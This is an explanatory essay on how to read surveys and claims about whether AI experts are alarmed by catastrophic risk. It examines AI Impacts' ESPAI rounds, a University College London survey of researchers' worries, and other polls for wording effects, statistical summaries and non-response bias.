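# How well informed is expert opinion on AI risk? Judging claims that leading experts are or are not alarmed

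## What it means to say that experts are alarmed

Expert opinion on AI risk is what people who study artificial intelligence or forecast its effects believe about the harm it could do. Most of the public learns of it second-hand, through news reports of surveys, open letters, resignations or officials' speeches, which usually reduce it to a claim that experts are or are not alarmed.

In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, found that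 only 3% of researchers named existential risk, meaning extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe, as their greatest worry about AI. Karanam, a member of the same team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

The claims that experts are alarmed and that they are not can both be true, even of the same people, because "alarmed" is used for several different opinions. A researcher may think catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and still name disinformation, which is already happening, when a questionnaire allows only one worry. If every researcher in a group answered this way, a survey about probabilities would find them all at 10%, while a survey about worries would find that none of them put extinction first.

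### Four meanings of "alarmed"

An expert whom a headline calls alarmed may hold any of these views:

- AI will become much more capable soon.
- AI has a substantial probability, such as 10%, of causing a catastrophe.
- Catastrophe is a greater worry than the other harms AI might do.
- The development of AI should slow down.

Only two of the four claims are forecasts. Ranking worries requires a view of what matters most, and wanting a slowdown requires a view of what it would achieve. Reports that experts are calm can cause the same confusion, because an expert can deny one of the four claims and accept the rest.

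Ruth, a hypothetical machine translation researcher, could hold any one of these views without the others. She might expect machines to outperform people at every job by 2032 but trust engineers to control them, and so put the chance of catastrophe near zero, worry mainly about unemployment, and want faster development for the sake of medicine. She might instead expect slow progress over fifty years, with a 10% chance that it ends in catastrophe, but worry most about fraud because it is hurting people now, and oppose a slowdown because she thinks only the careful developers would respect it. Or she might put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and still rank it above every other harm because it could not be undone, yet not want a slowdown because she thinks safety research needs more capable systems to work on. Finally, she might believe that AI has almost stopped improving and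 that talk of extinction is science fiction, but still want a slowdown because of the electricity AI uses or because its makers copied translators' work.

Real warnings tend to express one or two of these opinions, and readers supply the others. In November 2026 Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several from prominent people in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI from doing serious harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that comes about when AI systems do the work of improving AI, so this is first of all a forecast about speed, though Kokotajlo was also "scared, sad, and angry" about it. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking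 in a personal capacity, saw "a reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. That is a probability, if a vague one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, made a conditional claim: if AI goes through such a loop of self-improvement, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". None of these remarks, as quoted, asks for a slowdown. An open letter from July did: employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind urged the US government to coordinate one worldwide, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

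One small survey put questions close to all four meanings to the same people. The publication Cybernews polled 103 authors of work on AI and machine learning in October 2026. In the account of the Romanian site Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 46.6% thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) either exists already or will within two years. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The French magazine Alliancy, in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, reported that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Nearly 40% wanted slower progress on the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Yet when the question was about the main danger of the next ten years, the largest group, 37.9%, chose malicious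 use by people, ahead of AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. (Malicious use included biological weapons, so some of that group may have had a catastrophe in mind.)

These shares come from partly different groups of researchers. According to Playtech, only 29.1% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be negative. At least a tenth of the sample must therefore have given catastrophe a chance of 10% or more without expecting the overall effect to be negative. A sample of 103 is too small to support exact percentages for the whole field, but enough to show that researchers combine these opinions in different ways.

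In the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers who thought AGI inevitable with those who did not. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (keeping an AI system's aims in line with human ones) as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also more likely to favour developing AI as quickly as possible. They did not necessarily think AGI was near, since the question gave no dates, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out. Tech Brew also reported that four in ten of all the respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were for it. Those opposed did not necessarily want to slow down, because someone content with the present pace would also oppose going as fast as possible.

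### Why a non-expert has to rely on experts

Engineers can estimate the risk that a bridge will fail from how often similar bridges have failed. AI has never caused an extinction, so any probability that it will rests on arguments about how training shapes a system's behaviour, how quickly abilities will grow, and whether people would notice a failure in time to correct it. An outsider can follow the outline of such an argument but may not be able to find its flaws. Specialists also have trouble judging these arguments. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

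Some of the evidence is also secret. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. On this point, most AI researchers, like the general public, must now decide whether to trust the people who saw the data.

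A voter or an official who ignores the experts still acts on some estimate of the danger, perhaps one picked up from films or from briefly using a chatbot. Surveys of specialists have an advantage over such impressions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that they give access to the beliefs of people with direct knowledge of technical progress. It also warns that survey answers suffer from well-documented biases and vary considerably with the wording of the question.

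Deference is adopting a belief, or moving towards it, because someone better placed to know holds it. If a reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%, hears that a well-informed person puts it at 10%, and settles on 4%, the reader has partly deferred. Philosophers have competing theories about how much to defer when well-informed people disagree. But a non-expert who cannot check an argument can often check something about the people who make it, such as what they work on, what they predicted before, and who pays them.

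### Who the experts are, and how to add up their answers

In most surveys, an AI researcher is someone who publishes or works on AI systems, whether or not they have studied the risks. The term includes a medical imaging specialist who has never read a paper on catastrophic risk. People who work on catastrophic risk full-time are a much smaller, close-knit group; Mother Jones noted that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. A superforecaster is someone chosen for a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, usually on world events. Superforecasters are skilled at prediction but often have no special knowledge of AI, which makes them a useful comparison with researchers whose strength is knowledge of AI rather than prediction.

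Consensus means agreement among nearly all qualified people on a stated claim. A majority is less than that, and an average doesn't show agreement, because it can be calculated however much people disagree. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it was that advanced AI would, before 2050, cause extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Omni reported in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and still others said nobody knows enough to estimate it. An average of the estimates would leave out everyone who declined to give a number.

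Survey reports usually give a median, which is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, or a mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 4%, 10%, 15% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 18%. If the most worried researcher goes from 60% to 95%, the mean rises to 25% and the median stays at 10%. A few extreme answers can therefore change the mean considerably, and a reader who sees only the median can't tell whether anyone gave such answers.

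A journalist could accurately write, from the original five answers, that experts on average put the risk at 18%, that the typical expert puts it at 10%, that most experts put it at 10% or more, or that four experts in five put it at 15% or less. Some of these statements make the experts sound alarmed, and others make them sound fairly calm. There is no consensus among the five on any number.

### Questions to put to a claim

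Anyone with a claim about expert alarm or expert calm in hand can put seven questions to it. They apply equally to both.

1. Who answered? *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, with a question adapted from the 2023 survey by AI Impacts. Before the event began, the audience's median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment lay between 40% and 60%. The AI researchers' median in 2023 was 5%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction. Experts who gather for a conference, or who answer an unpaid questionnaire, have selected themselves as well.

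2. What question did they answer? A panel of 272 experts convened by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. "Catastrophic" there meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* made clear. A loss of $100 billion is a very long way from extinction. Dates slip in the retelling too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade". The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times article turned this into "this decade", which in 2026 had about four years left, and attributed the estimate to "researchers" in the plural. Hubinger had called the figure a personal view and said that the risk from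 today's models remains low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

3. How have their forecasts fared? Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it. The same people, however, have often predicted when AI would pass some test or master some task, and those predictions do reach resolution, the point at which one can compare a forecast with what happened. A good record there is indirect evidence about the larger question, and so is a bad one.

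4. How old is the opinion? The researchers in the AI Impacts survey of September 2026 gave their answers in December 2024. Those in the London paper of March 2026 gave theirs in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Opinion lag is the gap between what AI systems can do and what a group of experts believes they can do or soon will. It can exist on the day of a survey, and it widens if the technology moves on while the results wait for publication.

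5. Does their knowledge cover the risk? Skill at building AI systems may or may not bring insight into how governments, criminals or the systems themselves will behave later on. Karanam wrote that the value of the London answers lay in showing how the people closest to AI perceive its risks, and not in any power to predict. If that is right, it limits what the 3% can show about the size of the danger, just as it limits the 51%.

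6. What do they stand to gain or lose? Cynics told of in the Los Angeles Times suspect the biggest AI companies of talking up danger in order to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. People in the industry who play the danger down may want to avoid regulation. Independence can be a matter of access as well as money: METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation to see anything at all inside the company, and critics have questioned its ability to act as a check for that reason.

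7. How far should all this move the reader? The answer depends partly on what the reader believed before, and partly on which meaning of "alarmed" the evidence supports. A careful, recent survey of when researchers expect human-level AI could reasonably change someone's mind about dates by ten years and leave their view of a slowdown exactly where it was.

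## What the largest survey of AI researchers asked and found

The finding that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts describes it as the largest and longest-running survey of its kind, though the London survey had more respondents than any one round of ESPAI. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had already polled experts on these subjects in 2012 and 2013, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still lists their poll among the major ones. AI Impacts has now asked researchers nearly the same questions four times, so readers can follow changes in their opinions.

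### The 2024 round

In December 2024 AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published the year before at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one leading journal (JMLR). Portfolio reported that 2,052 people (10%) replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

The extinction-or-disempowerment question asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2024 was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents slightly different versions of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered any version, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

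The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes for 2023. A median can jump like this because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51 researchers in a hundred say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if two of the 51 switch to 10%. Something similar probably happened here. The 2023 figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) imply that about 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more that year, only four points below the share in 2024.

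Opinion about timing has changed more. The table gives the year by which respondents' combined answers imply a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also gives the year for "full automation of labour", which comes from a similar question about occupations.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment |
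|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

(For HLMI in the 2022 round, some accounts have 2060. That is the figure in the journal paper, whereas *2022 ai expert survey results*, an early report, had 2059.)

Portfolio pointed out that the wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, so the expected date moved 19 years earlier. Most of that shift came between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

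The researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked which worldwide rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current rate and 34% a slower one. A year earlier, 39% had chosen faster and 35% slower. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. There was more agreement about AI safety research, which AI Impacts defines as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. 72% wanted society to give it more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Someone can want both more safety research and faster progress, so the 72% are not a majority for slowing down.

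The 2024 respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. AI that makes false information easier to spread worried them most, with 83% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 46% for powerful AI with wrongly set goals and 43% for AI that causes a catastrophe. As Grace and colleagues observed of the same question in 2023, a scenario may deserve concern because it is probable or because it would be disastrous, so these ratings don't show which scenarios the researchers thought most likely.

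Some ESPAI results could also be used to report that experts are calm. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly. When AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet nearly half of the 68% who were optimistic on balance still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

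### What the risk question measures

AI Impacts varies the wording of its questions to find out how much wording matters. Besides the general question about extinction or disempowerment, it uses one version limited to cases caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and another limited to the next 100 years. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for both the general and 100-year versions, and 10% for the version about losing control.

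Those answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, and extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction by any route. Each respondent saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within any individual's answers. Perhaps the mention of control brought a particular chain of events to mind and made it seem more likely. Whatever the reason, a few words can produce a difference as large as that between 5% and 10%, and the median rose by no more than that between 2023 and 2024.

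The survey also asked every respondent to suppose that HLMI will exist one day, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported, and it was still 5% in 2023. The mean in 2023 was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered some of the higher answers.

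Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and that almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion. The objection applies to the question about five outcomes. But the questions about extinction or disempowerment don't include that assumption, and respondents gave higher answers to them, so the assumption can't have produced the headline figures.

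Dietterich also doubted that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer, and noted that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in 2023 and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. These criticisms are harder to answer, and AI Impacts concedes much of them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace called the forecasts rough estimates and saw little reason to think them highly reliable. She still thought them worth collecting, because they disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and because policy already rests on guesses, so it may as well rest on well-informed ones. Both reasons are good, but neither requires the 10% figure to be accurate. Even a quick, unexamined answer is evidence that a researcher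 does not dismiss the danger.

AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment in one question because it wanted to include disasters that would effectively end humanity's role in the world while leaving people alive. Nobody can tell how much of the 10% belongs to each, and some respondents may not have had extinction in mind at all. Grace thinks the part for literal extinction may be small, because some respondents described other disasters in their comments. A headline about researchers giving a 10% chance of "human extinction" leaves out disempowerment.

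It is also unclear whether people who type "5%" mean it. In an earlier study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked two groups of college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of the group that answered in the ordinary way. AI Impacts replied that someone who means a tiny number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It added that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave slightly higher numbers than the rest, whereas their numbers should be lower if reflection corrects the error. The first reply is persuasive when respondents have mathematical training. The second is weaker, since those respondents may have thought about AI because they were worried about it.

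Other critics question the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Scientific American reported that some researchers suspect the influence of effective altruism, a movement that Open Philanthropy helps promote. The movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answered that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which helps make the sample less biased. However, the money may be easy to find because these funders care about extinction, and their interest could affect which subjects a survey covers even if nobody tampers with the answers. AI Impacts has published the questions and anonymised answers from both rounds, so others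 can check the analysis.

### Why one survey gives several dates

HLMI arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour when they can do so for every occupation. In 2024 the respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and full automation a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. These gaps are surprising because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do all the tasks should be able to do all the jobs.

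Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they noticed two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The other is that before the question about full automation, respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

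The form of the answer matters too. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?") and the other half for probabilities ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). If people had settled views about the future, the two forms would give matching results. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, set out the raw answers from 2023, and they don't match:

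| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one of two forms of the question, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. Researchers asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked to name a probability gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40, twice as long as the first group's estimate.

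Each respondent supplies three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. To turn these answers into a single date, the analyst first fits a smooth curve to each person's points to estimate that person's probability for every other year, and then combines the curves.

For the first step, AI Impacts used a gamma distribution, a type of curve with only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found a respondent who had put the chance of an event at 90% after 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This seriously distorted that person's opinion, but the combined result hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that fit every answer exactly.

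The second step makes more difference. AI Impacts took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, so a few confident people can make the combined forecast much earlier. Averaging the years instead would be much worse. In 2023, a few enormous answers raised the mean wait until a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski preferred medians, while admitting great uncertainty about which method is best. Adamczewski also treated HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and weighted them equally. The combined forecast had a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. AI Impacts had drawn the much-quoted date of 2047 from the same survey. Most of the difference comes from counting the answers about occupations, which writers usually leave out. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date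 for either event, six of them only for HLMI and one for both.

A single date also doesn't show how much the researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them thought the chance of automation by 2048 was below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

The changes between rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost constant, so any effect of the wording should be similar each time. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. The 2023 round drew on six venues, up from two in 2022, but researchers from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved slightly earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers have come to expect advanced AI sooner since 2022, but poor evidence for any particular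 year, such as 2042.

### The nine in ten who did not reply

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results. In response, a commenter called lilly raised the problem of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Researchers unconcerned about AI risk might never have opened the survey, and their answers would have been different.

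The error could be large in the 2024 round. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and 1,489 people answered a version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. Of those, 51%, or about 759, put the probability at 10% or more. Nobody knows what the 18,385 people who didn't answer the question would have said.

- If all of them would have given less than 10%, the 759 are the only ones in the whole group who see so high a risk. They make up 759 ÷ 19,874, or 3.8%.
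- If all of them would have given at least 10%, only the 730 fall below it. The share at 10% or more is then (19,874 − 730) ÷ 19,874, or 96.3%.

If we assume nothing about the people who did not answer, the share of invited researchers who see at least a 10% risk could be anywhere from about 4% to about 96%. AI Impacts invited some people by mistake. If these mistakes were as common among people who did not answer as among those who did, about 15,300 people should have been invited, and the range becomes 5% to 95%.

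A poll's usual margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points here. That is much narrower than the range from 4% to 96% because it allows only for chance in drawing a random sample. The respondents were not a random sample of the people invited, because they chose whether to take part. Inviting twice as many researchers would shrink the margin of error, but the range would stay the same if nine in ten again failed to reply.

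Neither end of that range is believable, since each assumes that all the researchers who didn't respond would have answered the same way. The true share depends almost entirely on how they would have answered. If 30% of them would have given a probability of at least 10%, the overall share is 32%, and if 45% would have, it is 45%.

AI Impacts has tried to stop opinions about risk from affecting who takes part. It writes to researchers individually, offers payment (about $50 in 2023) and sends reminders. The 2023 invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions that year left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first appeared on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Researchers therefore did not quit in large numbers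 when they reached the questions about extinction, and any serious bias would have to come from people who never opened the survey.

People who work on AI safety may have been more likely to respond, which would have raised the numbers. AI Impacts tested this by asking how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the full 2023 sample. Only 10.3% said the subject was a particular interest. If that proportion was the same in 2024 and all of these people put the risk at 10% or more, the share at 10% or more would still be 45% without them.

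Sceptics may instead have stayed away on purpose. Dietterich, for example, read the questions in 2023, disliked their focus on existential risk and declined. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link for explaining why. Only 12 used it, and two of them wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have, such as support for slowing AI down. That is almost no evidence, but Grace suggested that such motives might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, and thought even that unlikely. If 10% of non-respondents did stay away for such reasons, all of them would have put the risk below 10%, and the rest resemble the people who answered, then the share who put the risk at 10% or more falls from 51% to 46%.

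Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because, she told Scientific American, she doesn't generally respond to strangers who email her asking for more work. She guessed that the people who do are more junior or keener to have their voices heard. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. An excess of junior researchers would therefore not have distorted that answer much, but keenness to be heard is harder to measure.

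AI Impacts also compared the people who replied in 2023 with those it had invited. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers with first degrees from Asia replied somewhat less often than average. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so the survey would have found more alarm if they had replied at the average rate.

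Most of these checks only compare respondents with other respondents, and even a respondent who has barely thought about AI risk may differ from someone who deletes the email. Nearly all of the checks also date from 2023, when 15% of those invited replied, compared with only 10% in 2024. AI Impacts has defended its response rates as normal for surveys with such long invitation lists. That is probably true, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. Grace herself proposed a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the reluctant people this attracts give different answers.

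Until someone does that, it helps to ask how strong the bias would have to be. For the true share to be as low as 20%, the researchers who did not answer would have to be only about a third as likely as those who did to see at least a 10% risk. That is a very large difference among people who mostly did not know what the survey was about, and the checks from 2023 give no sign of it. A modest difference would be enough to lower the share to 40%. It is therefore reasonable to believe that a large minority of researchers at these venues saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment at the end of 2024. The survey doesn't establish whether they were a majority, as the 51% figure suggests.

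AI Impacts also did not invite some people readers may think of as "AI researchers". Mitchell pointed out that the list of venues leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. Portfolio reported that the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The range from 4% to 96% applies only to people who were invited.

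Other sources can't easily fill the gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and a disproportionate number came from safety teams, so they may not be typical of employees at their companies.

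## Why other surveys seem to say something different

Surveys of AI experts can seem to contradict each other because they reached different people, asked different questions, or summarized the answers with different statistics. Most of the difference between ESPAI's 51% and the 3% from University College London comes from the questions.

### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues found AI researchers through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. They listed 165,226 people who had written papers in four AI-related categories since 2020, picked 99,516 of them at random and emailed them in the summer of 2024. Whereas ESPAI invites only authors at six selective venues, O'Donovan's list also included scientists and engineers from other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. Even so, 75% of respondents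 said their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

The team offered no payment and received 4,260 usable questionnaires, about 4% of the number it sent out, so non-response is at least as big a problem here as in ESPAI. About 126 respondents named existential risk, which means the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. But for the true share to reach even 20%, non-respondents would have to be about six times as likely as respondents to name existential risk, which is hard to believe.

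In the survey, 3,718 people wrote responses to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team tried software that sorts texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher divided a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51 after discussion. An answer that raised several worries could go into up to three categories, so the percentages add up to well over 100.

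Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. Incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%) followed, then misinformation (8.8%), lost jobs (7.1%), poor public understanding of AI (5.4%), effects on society in general (5.2%), hype (5.1%) and bias (4.5%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%.

Existential risk's rank depends partly on how the team drew the categories. Some researchers who fear advanced AI will have been counted under "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) or "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding all four to existential risk gives 12%, slightly more than malicious use. That is an upper limit, because some answers belong to two of these categories and some of the answers about safety may have concerned smaller dangers. Merging other categories can also lower existential risk's rank. O'Donovan and colleagues grouped four categories about how people use AI, and nearly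 25% of answers fell into at least one of them. No reasonable grouping makes extinction the leading worry, but the 3% figure for existential risk is the narrowest count of the people worried about losing control of AI.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, noticed that few of the people who wrote about misuse described a particular case, so one may have been thinking of forged essays and another of an engineered pandemic.

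### How 3% and 10% can both be right

ESPAI asks for the probability of one event, and opinions about fraud or unemployment don't affect the answer. The London questionnaire required researchers to compare everything that could go wrong, so someone who gave extinction a 10% chance could still write "fraud", and the 10% would not be recorded.

The London team found that 3% of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry, whereas ESPAI's 10% is the median estimate of how likely a single risk is. The London result would be the same whether the 97% who named something else all put the risk at 10% or at 1%.

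The two results would conflict only if people always worried most about whatever has the greatest expected harm, meaning the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, far more than anyone expects from fraud, so a researcher who believed the 10% and ranked worries this way would have to name extinction. Evidently, many researchers do not rank worries this way or do not hold the 10% with much conviction, and probably both are true. People ordinarily worry about what is close, familiar or already going wrong, and the probability they give in a questionnaire need not affect how they feel from day to day.

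ESPAI gives some evidence that survey results depend more on the question asked than on which researchers answer it. The sample that produced the 10% median in 2024 also rated false information as deserving more concern than an AI-caused catastrophe. The much smaller Cybernews poll found the same pattern.

The London answers do show something about researchers' priorities. Unprompted, more of them wrote about hype than about extinction, and most do not think of extinction first. Only 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them. A minister who wants to know which problems researchers see in current uses of AI will learn more from these answers than from ESPAI's probabilities.

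O'Donovan and colleagues also infer from the answers that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. But 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI because asking for probabilities hides the variety of researchers' views. That complaint is reasonable, and an open question about one worry does bring out the variety, but it doesn't show how likely respondents think any of these harms is.

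### What other groups of experts said

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. In February 2026, people due to attend estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. None gave less than 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in 2023, and the highest answer was 95%. Even in this group, about three-quarters put the risk at 50% or less.

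One critic objected that the organisers had invited guests who largely shared one outlook, which the critic guessed made up about 30% of thinking in the field. The organisers had also circulated essays promoting some of that outlook's priorities. The person who ran the survey conceded that a summit on existential risk selects for people with a certain view of it, but thought that many guests had made up their minds long before and had probably answered before reading much. Others pointed out that someone who decides that AI is no threat, or that powerful AI is a century away, is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety and so is never invited.

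The 25% figure may still be right. Some of the guests may have entered the field because they examined the arguments more closely than others and found them strong. But the figure can't show that, since it would be the same if the field had attracted people who were already anxious. It is good evidence of what leaders in AI safety believe, but only weak evidence that AI researchers in general have become more worried.

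The question also differed from ESPAI's in that it set a deadline of 2100 and did not name AI as the cause. One respondent had nuclear war in mind. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad.

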